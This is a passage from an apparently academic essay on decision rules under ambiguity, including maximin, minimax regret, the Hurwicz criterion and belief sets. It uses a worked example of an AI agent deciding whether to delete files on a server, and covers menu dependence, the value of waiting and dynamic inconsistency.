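Gustafsson suggests making the division into states less arbitrary by treating two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. He admits that this would probably produce an enormous number of states. Schwarz objects in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance* that dividing states this way can lead to bad bets. For example, someone who has seen 1,000 black ravens might have to bet on whether the next one will be black. There are more ways for a raven not to be black than to be black, so treating each way as an equally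 probable state favours betting against black.

Schwarz draws the harsher conclusion that every rule for choosing without probabilities is terrible, which he thinks helps to explain why a rational agent always has some probabilities, even if they are vague. He notes that critics have contested several of the proof's five conditions, but replies that an agent that cared only about its own immediate pleasure would have none of their reasons for breaking them and would face the same contradiction. His example against maximin is a bet on the contents of a discarded plastic bag. An agent following maximin would refuse the bet, even though it would lose only a penny if the bag contained a red tetrahedron with certain initials on it in green ink, and would otherwise win a million pounds.

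The example works because everyone knows that such a tetrahedron is extremely unlikely. An agent that can rule out high probabilities isn't completely ignorant, and it can use a belief set instead of a list of states. If every distribution in the set makes the tetrahedron very improbable, the agent will accept the bet even if it maximises the lowest expected utility. Schwarz's objection is therefore strongest against agents that ignore what they know. It has less force in the server case, where the agent may have no idea whether a backup exists.

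Given Gustafsson's result, it is unreasonable to reject a rule just because it has a defect, and more useful to ask which defects a designer can manage. Discarding dominated options removes the obvious violations of strong dominance. Sensitivity to splitting states is harder to manage when the agent writes its own list of states, because a longer list may change its decision without anyone noticing.

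### When an unchosen option changes the choice

Minimax regret is the only one of the four rules that fails the added-option condition. This failure is called menu dependence, and adding one option to the server example shows it. Suppose the agent can also move all work to a spare server. This has a poor payoff if the folder didn't need protecting, but it saves the files if they are in use with no backup. Its payoffs are −20, −20 and 20.

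| Regret | Files unused | In use and backed up | In use and not backed up | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 0 | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Archive first | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Ask the owner | 7 | 4 | 17 | 17 |
| Move all work | 30 | 27 | 0 | 30 |

Without the spare server, archiving had a largest regret of 3 and asking had 7, so the agent archived. With the spare server available, the largest regrets are 20 and 17, so the agent asks. It doesn't use the spare server, and the payoffs of archiving and asking are unchanged in every state. But the new option raises the best available payoff in the third column from 3 to 20, which adds 17 to every old regret there. Archiving and asking now both have their largest regret in that column, where asking has the higher payoff.

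Adding an option made the agent more cautious here, but it can also make it less cautious. Suppose that instead of the spare server, the fourth option is to wipe the whole machine and rent it out, with payoffs of 200, −50 and −300. Its largest regret is 303, so the agent rejects it. But the other options all fall far short of 200 in the first column, so their largest regrets are now 190 for deleting, 192 for archiving and 197 for asking. Adding a reckless option that the agent rejects has therefore led it to delete the files, the most dangerous of the original three actions.

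This effect has a limit. Gulko and Leung (2015), in *Maximin Safety*, point out that a dominated option can't raise the best payoff in any state, so adding one leaves the regrets of the existing options unchanged. Their example is someone deciding how to spend $10 on lottery tickets, whose choice shouldn't depend on whether they could also burn the money. People don't always meet even this condition. In an experiment Gulko and Leung describe, 36 percent of people chose a good pen over $6 in cash, and 46 percent of another group did so when an ugly pen was also available.

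Gulko and Leung propose a rule, maximin safety, that allows for such effects. The agent measures how far each option's payoff is above the worst available payoff in each state, and picks the option whose smallest margin is largest. In the original server table, it picks archiving. Adding the option of wiping the machine without renting it out, with payoffs of 0, −50 and −300, changes the choice, even though this option is worse than every other option in every state. The smallest margins become 10 for deleting, 8 for archiving and 3 for asking, so the agent deletes. The rule may describe how shoppers choose, but it is a poor rule for an agent with dangerous tools.

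Repairing minimax regret in the obvious way, by comparing options two at a time and ignoring the rest of the menu, can produce cycles. If three options have payoffs (10, 4, 0), (0, 10, 4) and (4, 0, 10), the first has a smaller largest regret than the second, the second than the third, and the third than the first, by 6 to 10 each time. The agent therefore has no best option.

Some theorists defend menu dependence instead of trying to remove it. Stoye (2011), in a paper on statistical decisions under ambiguity, characterises maximin, the Hurwicz criterion, minimax regret and expected utility within one framework. He finds that von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom selects minimax regret over maximin. The axiom requires an agent that prefers one option to another to keep that preference when a lottery might replace either of them with the same third option.

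Maximin breaks this axiom in the server example. An agent using maximin prefers asking to archiving. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent's choice takes effect or the operator moves all work to the spare server. Asking then has expected payoffs of −8.5, −8.5 and 11.5, while archiving has −6, −6.5 and 10, so the agent prefers archiving. An agent using minimax regret on the original three options archives with or without the toss, because the toss only halves each option's regret. Maximin avoids menu dependence but lets an event outside the agent's control affect its choice, much as it does with the bonus.

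Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of the added-option condition as the behavioural sign that an agent perceives ambiguity. An agent with one settled probability distribution never violates the condition, because a new option doesn't change the expected utility of the old ones. The economist Klaus Nehring has defended menu dependence on related grounds. He argues that if an agent has suspended judgement between several views, its best choice is a compromise between them, and a compromise can reasonably depend on all the available options. Savage's three administrators are in this position. The one who is sure that nobody needs the files has a much bigger complaint about archiving when renting out the machine is also an option.

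Menus can also carry information. If a company keeps a spare server ready, the work on the main one may be valuable. The agent should then revise its states, payoffs or belief set, which can change the choice under any rule. But that doesn't justify changing the choice when only the menu changes and the rest of the table stays the same.

The defence shows that menu dependence can be coherent. It is less reassuring for AI agents, which often generate their own options or get them from their tools. Two copies of an agent with the same payoffs and information could act differently because only one thought of renting out the machine. Someone who wanted the files gone could also influence the agent's choice by suggesting that option, even if the agent rejected it. A company that relies on minimax regret should therefore fix the menu in advance, or at least record every option the agent considered.

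Menu dependence shrinks as evidence accumulates, if the agent uses that evidence in the right way. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, extend Stoye's work to agents that give each distribution in a belief set a weight from 0 to 1. The agent multiplies each expected regret by the weight of its distribution and then finds the largest. This is minimax regret over the belief set when all the weights are 1, and it becomes ordinary expected utility, with no menu dependence, when only one distribution has a nonzero weight.

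In Halpern and Leung's example, a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes has fallen downstairs and broken either one or ten of them. Continuing the delivery has utility 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back has utility 0 in both cases, and checking first has utility 5,001 or −4,999. Under minimax regret the robot checks, because its largest regret is then 4,999, against 10,000 for each alternative. A passer-by then tells it that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This evidence is about 2.6 times as likely with one broken as with ten, so the weight of the ten-broken distribution falls to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret of continuing drops to about 3,900, and the robot continues. With an unweighted belief set it would still check, because each distribution still gives probability 1 to its own number of broken cupcakes. They note that this way of updating is appropriate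 only if the process that produces the evidence stays the same.

### Weighting the outcomes in between

The Hurwicz criterion avoids menu dependence but ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* proposes to fix this with a weight for each rank of payoff. The agent sorts an option's payoffs from worst to best and computes

score = w₁ × worst + w₂ × second worst + … + wₙ × best,

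where the weights add up to 1. Putting all the weight on the first and last ranks gives the ordinary Hurwicz criterion, and equal weights give the Laplace rule.

In the server example, the generalised rule with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores deleting at −46.2, archiving at 3.7 and asking at 3, so the agent archives. If the payoff from archiving in the second state were 0 instead of 7, its score would drop to 1.6 and the agent would ask. Under the ordinary criterion, that change would not affect archiving's score at any value of α. The generalised rule can also pick share B in Denœux's investment example, for instance with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, whereas the ordinary criterion never does.

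The post derives the rule from six conditions, one of which, the summation condition, is too strong as stated. It says that if a is as good as b, and c is as good as d, then a + c is as good as b + d. The options (0, 2) and (2, 0) are equally good because the rule weights payoffs only by rank. Adding (0, 2) to each gives (0, 4) and (2, 2), which must also be equally good under the condition. Their scores are 4w₂ and 2, so w₂ must be 1/2. Taken literally, the condition therefore allows only equal weights. However, the post's proof only adds options whose payoffs rise in the same order across the states, so the result still holds if the condition is limited to such options.

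If every weight is above zero, the generalised rule satisfies strong dominance. By Gustafsson's theorem it must then fail another condition, and it fails the one about splitting states. Suppose the agent divides "in use and not backed up" into two identical states. Archiving then has four payoffs, 0, 0, 7 and 8, and the operator must supply four weights. If these are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, archiving scores 2.2 and the agent asks, although it has learned nothing. A company using this rule would have to publish a set of weights for every size of table its agent might draw up and say when the agent may divide a state.

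## What the pessimism weight depends on

The ordinary Hurwicz criterion needs only one published number, the pessimism weight α. The same α can lead to different actions depending on the payoffs, the list of states, the belief set and the point from which the agent measures gains and losses. A reader therefore can't safely infer that an agent with α = 0.05 will be bold or that one with α = 0.9 will be very cautious.

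### The size of the catastrophe

In the server example, destroying the only copy of files in use has a payoff of −100. Suppose the payoff is −L instead, so that a larger L means a worse loss. Deleting then scores 10 − (10 + L)α, archiving still scores 8 − 8α, and the agent deletes whenever

α < 2 / (L + 2).

(If L is below 1.2, asking overtakes deleting slightly earlier.)

| L | The agent deletes when α is below |
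|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 |

With α = 0.05, the agent deletes if L is 10 and archives if L is 100, switching at L = 38. More generally, an agent accepts a worst-case loss of up to (1 − α)/α for each unit of best-case gain. This limit is 19 when α is 0.05, 1 when it is 0.5, and 1/9 when it is 0.9. The value of α therefore means little to someone who doesn't know how the agent values gains and losses.

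Only the ratio between the catastrophic loss and the ordinary gains matters, and somebody has to choose it. A scoring system with a floor sets it implicitly. If scores run only from −10 to 10, losing one folder and losing all the company's records may both score −10, and an agent with α = 0.1 will risk either.

A similar dependence appears in the training of language models on human feedback, where a reward model estimates how much people would like each answer. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a pessimistic reward for cases where the uncertainty follows a bell curve:

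pessimistic reward = μ − σ² / 2β

Here μ is the average estimate, σ² is its variance, and β is the strength of a separate penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Nobody tunes the pessimism directly, but changing β changes it. If μ is 5 and σ is 2, the reward is 3 when β is 1 and 4 when β is 2, so raising β to hold the model closer to its starting point also reduces the pessimism. The pessimism depends on the scale of the rewards too. If someone multiplies all rewards by ten and leaves β at 1, μ rises from 5 to 50, but the deduction for variance rises from 2 to 200.

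### A disaster that no option prevents

Now suppose the agent adds a fourth state to the original table, in which the whole disk system fails and every option yields −100.

| Option | Files unused | In use and backed up | In use and not backed up | Disk system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | 6 | −100 | −100 |
| Archive first | 8 | 7 | 0 | −100 |
| Ask the owner | 3 | 3 | 3 | −100 |

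All three worst payoffs are now equal, so only the best payoffs separate the options. The agent deletes at every α below 1 and is indifferent at α = 1. An operator who set α to 0.99 for safety would get the same choice as one who set it to 0. An agent using minimax regret would still archive, because a state in which every option has the same payoff adds no regret. An agent using the Laplace rule would also still archive, because each option's total falls by the same 100.

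The tie doesn't have to be exact. If the shared disaster has a payoff of −D, with D between 0 and 100, the agent deletes when α is below 2 / (102 − D). That limit is 0.04 for D = 50, 0.17 for D = 90 and 0.67 for D = 99.

Adding a state in which every option has the same high payoff has the opposite effect. If another firm buys the company in the fourth state and every option yields 50, the best payoffs are equal and the agent asks at every α above 0. If the table includes both this state and the disaster, all three options have the same score at every α.

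This violates the sure-thing principle, and it follows from counting only the extremes, as the Arrow–Hurwicz theorem requires. It is a practical problem for AI agents because a thorough agent will think of fires, wars and attacks that would ruin everything regardless of what it does. Its α may restrain it less as it spends longer listing such dangers.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a philosophical paper on how much weight to give the far future, suggests covering unforeseen possibilities with a "catchall" state. That works reasonably well for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the catchall's small probability limits its influence. An agent without probabilities has no such limit. If someone gives the catchall a payoff of −100 for every option, the agent deletes.

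Dropping any state in which all the options have the same payoff is a fragile repair. If archiving or asking would save a single file from the disk failure, their payoffs in that state might be −99, and the state would stay in the table. The agent would then delete whenever α is below 2/3. Weighting every rank of payoff is more robust. With the weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 from the earlier example, the agent still archives under the generalised rule.

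The more common fix is to exclude states that are too implausible to count. This requires at least a rough idea of their probabilities, and it gives a lot of power to whoever sets the cut-off. Suppose a strict cut-off removes both the disk failure and the state in which the only copy is in use. Deleting then scores 10 − 4α and archiving scores 8 − α, so the agent deletes for α up to 2/3 instead of 1/51. Few operators would change α by that much. Regulators who must decide which dangers are plausible enough to consider have the same power. If the agent judges plausibility, a careless judgement can undo the effect of the α the company published.

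A cap on the probability does less damage than a cut-off. Suppose the agent knows that the chance of a disk failure is at most q, and knows nothing about the other three states. The worst expected utility is still −100 for deleting, but only −100q for archiving, so the agent deletes when

α < 2 / (102 − 100q).

If q is 1 percent, the limit is 2/101, almost the original 1/51. Even if q is 50 percent, it is only about 0.04. A very rough upper bound is therefore enough to deal with the shared disaster without dropping the state that matters. This is a good reason to use a belief set instead of a bare list of states, but someone must then choose the belief set.

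### The belief set behind the number

A wide belief set with a moderate α can produce exactly the same choices as a narrow one with an extreme α. Take a bet that pays 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise, where the event's probability may be anything within r of a central estimate m. Its α-maxmin score is

α(m − r) + (1 − α)(m + r) = m − (2α − 1)r.

Only the product (2α − 1)r affects the score, so an agent can have a larger r and a smaller α without valuing the bet differently. *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Hartmann, 2021) gives an example with three states in which this holds for every option. An agent with α = 5/8 and a belief set of radius 1/4 makes the same choices as one with α = 3/4 and radius 1/8, or α = 1 and radius 1/16. In each case (2α − 1)r is 1/16. A company could describe this agent as moderately or maximally pessimistic, and nobody could refute either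 description from its choices.

Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, show exactly when two such descriptions are equivalent. Unless the agent's belief set contains only one distribution, its choices determine whether α is above, below or equal to 1/2. If α is above or below 1/2, a range of values may fit the same choices, each with its own belief set.

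The descriptions can stop being equivalent when the agent learns something. In an example from Frick and colleagues, one agent has α = 3/4 and thinks the probability of state 1 is between 1/6 and 5/6. Another has α = 1 and a range from 1/3 to 2/3. Both divide the remaining probability equally between states 2 and 3. At first the two agents make identical choices, so an auditor who tested them before deployment would find no difference. Each values a bet that pays 1 in state 1 at 1/3. Then they learn that state 3 is false, and each updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The first agent's range becomes 2/7 to 10/11 and the second's 1/2 to 4/5, so they now value the bet at about 0.44 and 0.5. If each can exchange the bet for a certain 0.47, the first does so and the second keeps the bet.

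Frick and colleagues show that an observer can determine both the agent's set of distributions and α, unless the set contains only one distribution. The observer needs to know the choices the agent makes when forced and which comparisons the agent regards as uncontroversial, meaning that one option is at least as good as the other under every distribution in the set. An earlier method tried to separate the set from α using forced choices alone, but *The α-MEU model* (Eichberger, Grant and colleagues, 2011) showed that with finitely many states the method's axioms allow only α = 0 or α = 1.

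If a software agent has an explicit belief set, the obvious solution is to record it directly. Comparing agents by α still takes some care. If two agents have the same utilities and belief set, the one with the higher α is more averse to ambiguity. If their belief sets differ, the agent with the higher α still puts more weight on an option's guaranteed level relative to its potential, but it may take more risks because its belief set leaves out the bad distributions.

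We can even remove α and put all the pessimism into the belief set. Vanessa Kosoy found a short proof of this while working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory she developed with Alex Appel. AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, describes it as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for agents whose real environment may lie outside all the hypotheses they can consider. Infra-Bayesian agents normally use maximin over a belief set, and Kosoy asked what would change if they used the Hurwicz criterion instead.

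Let Θ be the belief set, a* an option that the Hurwicz criterion chooses, and μ* the distribution in Θ most favourable to a*. Mixing each distribution μ in Θ with μ*, with weight α on μ and 1 − α on μ*, gives a new set, Θ′. The proof that maximin on Θ′ leads to a Hurwicz choice on Θ has three steps.

1. For any option a, the lowest expected utility over Θ′ is α times its lowest over Θ, plus 1 − α times its expected utility under μ*.
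2. The expected utility of a under μ* can't exceed its highest over Θ. So the maximin score of a on Θ′ is never higher than its Hurwicz score on Θ.
3. For a* the two scores are equal, because μ* is the distribution that suits it best. Since a* has the highest Hurwicz score, no option can beat it under maximin on Θ′. Any option that ties with it there must also have the highest Hurwicz score.

On the server, an agent that has α = 0.5 and no information chooses to archive the files. Archiving does best when the files are unused, so Θ′ contains the distributions that give "unused" a probability of at least 50 percent. The agent therefore makes the same choice as a completely pessimistic agent that is certain the files are at least 50 percent likely to be unused.

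That description holds only for this table. If α is 0.1, Θ′ gives at least 90 percent to "unused". If the agent can also move all work to the spare server from the earlier example, with payoffs of −20, −20 and 20, that option scores 16 and becomes the Hurwicz choice. It does best when the only copy is in use, so Θ′ now gives at least 90 percent to that state, even though the evidence is the same. Changing the payoffs can also reverse the implied beliefs, since μ* depends on them.

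Kosoy presents the result as a reduction, not as a reason to adopt the Hurwicz criterion. She notes that if the original belief set favours simple world-models, the new one does too, provided the utility function is simple and α isn't too small. If the utility function is complicated, the new set's bias reflects the agent's goals. An operator could therefore do without α in principle, but would then have to inspect a belief set that partly encodes those goals.

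Many learning systems can be very cautious without having an α to publish, because their pessimism is in the set of models they plan over. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) examines methods for learning from a fixed record of past behaviour. Some keep the agent close to actions that the record covers, and the paper shows that such restrictions correspond to worst-case planning over particular sets of models.

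### Which way pessimism pushes

Raising α doesn't always favour the option people would call cautious. In a model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a person can work either on reducing the risk of human extinction or on a charitable project with nearer-term benefits. The post treats two cases separately, and the table below shows the payoffs for both.

| Option | Catastrophe regardless | Extinction work decides | Safe regardless |
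|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term project | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Extinction work | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In the first case, work to prevent extinction would certainly be enough to prevent a catastrophe but may be unnecessary, so only the last two columns apply. The near-term project scores 101 − 100α and extinction work scores 100, so any α above 0.01 favours extinction work. In the second case, extinction work is necessary but may not be enough, so only the first two columns apply. Extinction work scores 100 − 100α and the near-term project scores 1, so any α above 0.99 favours the near-term project.

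The post's author finds the second case more realistic and concludes that ambiguity aversion would then count against extinction work. The direction is right, but with these payoffs α changes the choice only above 0.99. With all three columns in the table, α has no effect. The near-term project's best and worst cases are each better by 1, so the Hurwicz criterion chooses it at every α, even though it is 99 worse in the middle column. Minimax regret chooses extinction work, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 99 for the near-term project.

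*The Case for Strong Longtermism* replies to the general worry by distinguishing aversion to ambiguity about the state of the world from aversion to ambiguity about the difference that one's own action makes. Suppose you already stand to win $100 if a ball from an urn of unknown composition is red, and someone offers you a free bet on black, either on the same urn or on one known to be half black. Betting on the known urn gives you a known chance of winning that bet, but betting on the same urn guarantees you $100 overall. Someone who dislikes ambiguity in the total should choose the same urn. Likewise, the paper argues, the risk of extinction is already very ambiguous, and there is no reason to think that preparing for pandemics makes it more so. It also holds that ambiguity aversion is irrational, a claim philosophers still dispute.

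An AI agent could also apply α to the difference it makes. It would subtract the payoff of a default action from each action's payoff in every state, then find the best and worst differences. This solves the shared-disaster problem, because every difference in that state is zero. The result then depends heavily on the choice of default, as the server example shows.

| Default | Deletes | Archives | Asks |
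|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the files and ask | α below 0.02 | α from 0.02 to 0.625 | α above 0.625 |
| Archive | never | α above 0.375 | α below 0.375 |
| Delete | α above 0.98 | α from 0.375 to 0.98 | α below 0.375 |

The last row could describe a server with a scheduled clean-up job that deletes the folder unless the agent intervenes. A completely pessimistic agent lets the job run because intervening might be a small waste, whereas letting it run counts as making no difference, even if it destroys the only copy. The post *Better difference-making views* similarly objects that standard aversion to risk in the difference one makes privileges a default and may lead to inaction. It notes that some of its objections extend to ambiguity.

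Pessimism causes a further problem when several agents act at once. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes two people who bet to save lives, one on black and the other on red. Each can bet on an urn with equal numbers of both colours, where a win saves 10 lives, or on an urn whose share of black is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent, where a win does as much good as saving 10.5. If each has α above 0.62 and looks only at her own contribution, both choose the known urn. Exactly one of them wins, and 10 lives are saved. If both had chosen the other urn, exactly one would still have won, doing as much good as saving 10.5 lives. A company that runs many copies of a cautious agent could get worse results in the same way.

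Economists find that whether ambiguity aversion increases or decreases precaution can also depend on the kind of precaution and its timing. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, give conditions under which ambiguity aversion increases spending on measures that make a loss smaller but decreases spending on measures that make the loss less likely. On a server, keeping backups might be an example of the first and testing commands before running them an example of the second. Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, finds plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion increases both if the effort comes one period before the outcome.

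### What to publish beside α

A defender of the parameter can reply that every decision theory needs payoffs and states. This is a good answer to the complaint about the size of the catastrophe, because expected utility is just as sensitive to L. The defender can add that a published α can at least be inspected, unlike a judgement about caution hidden in the payoffs or the probabilities.

The reply works less well for the shared disaster, which changes the Hurwicz choice but not the choice under expected utility, the Laplace rule or minimax regret. Nor does it make α comparable between agents. To make α informative, a company would have to publish several other things with it:

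- **The payoff scale**, with the values of some familiar losses, such as a deleted folder and a deleted customer database, and any floor on the scores.
- **The states**, including who may add or remove them, the cut-off for implausible ones and who sets it.
- **The belief set**, and how the agent revises it when it learns something.
- **The default**, if the agent measures differences instead of total payoffs.
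- **The options** the agent considered, and how it breaks ties.

Much of this changes from one decision to the next, so the agent would have to log it as it works. The log could be shorter if it marked the decisions that α settled. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst in the face of uncertainty* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) studies a rule that ranks one option above another only if the first does at least as well in both the worst and the best case. It also shows how a fixed α can settle the remaining comparisons. In the original server table, α settles every comparison. If the agent knows that 90 percent of such folders are unused, archiving beats asking in both the worst and the best case, and α matters only for the comparisons with deleting.

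For those decisions the log could also record how close the agent came to acting differently. With α = 0.05 and the original payoffs, the entry would show that the agent archived, and that it would have deleted if either α had been below 0.02 or it had valued the lost files at less than 38 instead of 100. A reviewer who knows what the files were worth can check whether it was less than 38 without having an opinion about α.

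## Irreversible choices, waiting and learning

An agent on a server usually acts, sees what happens and acts again, and each action affects what it can do later. If it archives the folder, it can still restore or delete the files next week, but if it deletes the only copy, it no longer has that choice. The payoff of −100 records the harm of losing the files, but a one-shot table doesn't show that archiving lets the agent change its decision later, or that the agent might learn something useful before then.

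### The value of waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the freedom to choose later has value even to an agent that has probabilities and maximises expected utility. Arrow and Fisher considered development that permanently destroys a natural area. A planner who will later learn more about the area's value, but who decides today as if no new information were coming, will develop too readily.

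The same mistake is possible on the server. Suppose the probabilities of the three states are 90, 9.5 and 0.5 percent, and a restore test will reveal the true state by morning. An agent that ignores the test sees no point in waiting, because deletion has the highest expected utility today (9.07) and nothing suggests that this will change. But an agent that waits can delete the files if nobody needs them, archive them if they are in use and backed up, and ask the owner if there is no backup. Before any cost of delay, that plan has an expected utility of

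0.9 × 10 + 0.095 × 7 + 0.005 × 3 = 9.68.

The difference of 0.61 is the option value of waiting. Most of it, 0.515, comes from the half-percent chance that the agent would have destroyed the only copy.

The agent should wait only if the expected benefit of learning more outweighs the harm from delay. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, point out that waiting can be so much worse than acting that it is prudent to act before all the facts are in. If the disk is nearly full and a payroll job will crash at midnight, the agent may have to free some space without the test result.

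A one-shot rule can account for waiting if the table lists whole plans as options, such as "wait, then delete the files if they are unused and archive them otherwise". With three actions and three possible test results, there are 27 plans that begin with waiting. The rules for severe uncertainty can all rank these plans, but the value of the information gained by waiting differs greatly from rule to rule.

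### Paying for information

If running the test reduces every payoff by 1, waiting and then choosing the best action has payoffs of 9, 6 and 2. As the earlier discussion of Savage showed, an agent using maximin refuses such a test and one using minimax regret runs it. Under the Hurwicz criterion, the test scores 9 − 7α. This beats archiving's 8 − 8α at every α, deleting's 10 − 110α when α is above 1/103, and asking's 3 when α is below 6/7. An agent using this criterion therefore runs the test for any α between about 0.01 and 0.86.

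The highest price that each agent would pay shows the differences more clearly.

| Agent | Highest price for the test |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, probabilities of 90, 9.5 and 0.5 percent | 0.61 |
| Expected utility, probabilities of 90, 7 and 3 percent | 1.89 |
| Minimax regret | 3 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.01 | 1.03 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Maximin | 0 |

The objection to maximin is that it refuses the test at any price above zero. Refusing to pay 1 isn't absurd, since an agent with the probabilities in the top row refuses too. But an agent that asks the owner instead of paying c for the test acts as if the chance that the folder holds the only copy of something in use were at least 1 − c/4. At a price of 0.01, that means a chance of at least 99.75 percent. A maximin agent also knows no more the next day, so it refuses again unless a designer gives it another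 source of knowledge, such as a mentor.

A defender of maximin has two replies. The first is that if an adversary controls the state and can always bring about the worst one, the agent should already assume what the test would show. This applies to an attack but not to an ordinary folder. The second and better reply is that an agent usually knows something about how likely the states are. If it knows that 90 percent of such folders are unused, its lowest expected utility is 8.3 with the test and 7.2 with archiving, the best alternative. An agent that maximises its lowest expected utility then runs the test, and would do so even if testing reduced utility by up to 2.1. Refusing the test is therefore a much bigger problem for maximin over bare states than for maximin over a reasonable belief set.

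Minimax regret can err in the other direction, toward too much testing, because a reliable test limits the regret in every state to the amount the test takes off the payoff. Under this rule, Halpern and Leung's cupcake robot inspects its load even though inspection lowers its payoff by 4,999 and a wrong choice would lower it by at most 10,000. With the same payoffs, maximin sends the robot back for new cupcakes, and the Hurwicz criterion has it inspect only if α is between 0.4999 and 0.5001.

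### When pessimism hastens a permanent step

Economists who study the timing of investments have found that a more pessimistic agent may or may not put off a permanent step for longer, depending on whether the step leaves the agent exposed to the uncertainty or ends that exposure.

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* shows that more risk raises the value of an opportunity to make an irreversible investment, but more ambiguity lowers it. A firm can decline to invest if the news is bad, so when it knows the probabilities, a wider spread of outcomes adds more to its possible gains than to its possible losses. A firm that judges the opportunity by the worst distribution in its belief set doesn't benefit when ambiguity enlarges that set, because added distributions can lower the minimum value but never raise it.

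Waiting is then worth less to the pessimistic firm, which may act sooner. Huang and Yu (2019), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, study an α-maxmin investor who can exchange an asset for a fixed sum at any time and knows the asset's growth and volatility only within ranges. Under the conditions they analyse, an investor with a higher α makes the exchange sooner. In other models, the returns stay ambiguous after the firm invests, and ambiguity aversion can delay the investment.

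Deleting the folder resembles those other models, since the agent's payoff still depends on what the files turn out to be. But suppose that instead of asking the owner, the agent could sell the disk unread for a guaranteed payoff of 3. With α above 6/7, it would choose this irreversible sale over the test, which lowers its payoff by 1. An operator who raises α to prevent irreversible actions should therefore check whether any of those actions has a guaranteed payoff.

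### Plans that the agent later abandons

An agent that learns may also make a plan, receive news that the plan allowed for, and no longer want to carry it out. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. Valuing information more accurately can't solve it, and it can arise even in Ellsberg's urn problem.

Of 90 balls, 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A winning bet pays 1. An agent using maximin over the belief set prefers betting on "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3, to betting on "red or yellow", which may win with probability as low as 1/3. Someone then draws a ball and truthfully announces that it isn't yellow.

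If b is the original chance of black, Bayes' rule gives black a new probability of b / (1/3 + b). This ranges from 0 to 2/3, so the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. The bet on "black or yellow" can now win only on black, so its lowest expected payoff is 0, against 1/3 for the other bet, and the agent wants to switch. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won and the agent would have been indifferent. So the agent starts with a strict preference that it would lose after either announcement.

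The α-maxmin scores show how far the problem extends.

| Bet | Before the announcement | After "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1 − 2α/3 | 1 − 2α/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 − 2α/3 |

When α is above 1/2, the agent prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" before the announcement. It reverses that preference afterwards, because "red or yellow" then scores higher at every α. An agent with α below 1/2 reverses on a different pair of bets. It prefers black alone to red alone beforehand, but red to black once it knows the ball isn't yellow.

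A trader could exploit this. Suppose a maximin agent holds the bet on "red or yellow". It will pay 0.1 to exchange it for "black or yellow", and another 0.1 to change back if it then hears that the ball isn't yellow. Whatever the colour, it ends up worse off than if it had done nothing. An agent that foresees its own reversal avoids this loss but, oddly, would pay to avoid free information. It knows that hearing the announcement will lead it to the bet with the lower initial score, so it would pay up to (2α − 1)/3 not to hear it. With α = 1, that is 1/3 of the payout from a winning bet.

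An agent that updates a single probability distribution by Bayes' rule never has this difficulty. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, cite a proof by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton that, under minimal assumptions, only expected utility avoids such reversals. Every remedy for the other rules involves a trade-off.

### Committing to a plan

An agent can choose a plan at the start and carry it out even if its preferences later change. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) contrasts this approach with that of an agent that foresees it would abandon the plan and so settles for a less attractive one that it will follow. Committing to a plan is easier for software than for people, because an operator can approve the plan and write code that executes it.

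The drawback is that a plan with the best worst case across all possible outcomes can be a poor response to the outcome that occurs. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) discusses Stoye's example of a trial that assigns 1,100 people to two treatments by coin tosses. Suppose 99 of the 100 people on treatment A do well, as do 550 of the 1,000 on treatment B. The minimax regret plan selects the treatment whose successes exceed half its patients by the larger number. That number is 49 for A and 50 for B, so the plan selects B, although the success rates are 99 percent for A and 55 percent for B.

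A coin would almost never split 1,100 people so unevenly, so handling that split badly adds very little to the plan's expected loss. But Lim and Park also simulated trials with 1,000 observations and found a non-negligible chance that the plan would choose one treatment while a standard significance test favoured the other, particularly when success rates were close to 0 or 1.

Their other example doesn't depend on a freak result in the same way. A policymaker has studies of a policy from two other locations. The policy's true effect at home may differ by up to 2 from its effect in the first location and by up to 1 from its effect in the second. Both estimates have a standard error of 1. The minimax regret plan uses only the second study, because it is more relevant. If the first study estimates an effect of 5 and the second an effect of −0.05, the plan rejects the policy. Yet subtracting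 1.96 from the first estimate for sampling error and 2 for the difference between locations still leaves an effect of about 1 at home.

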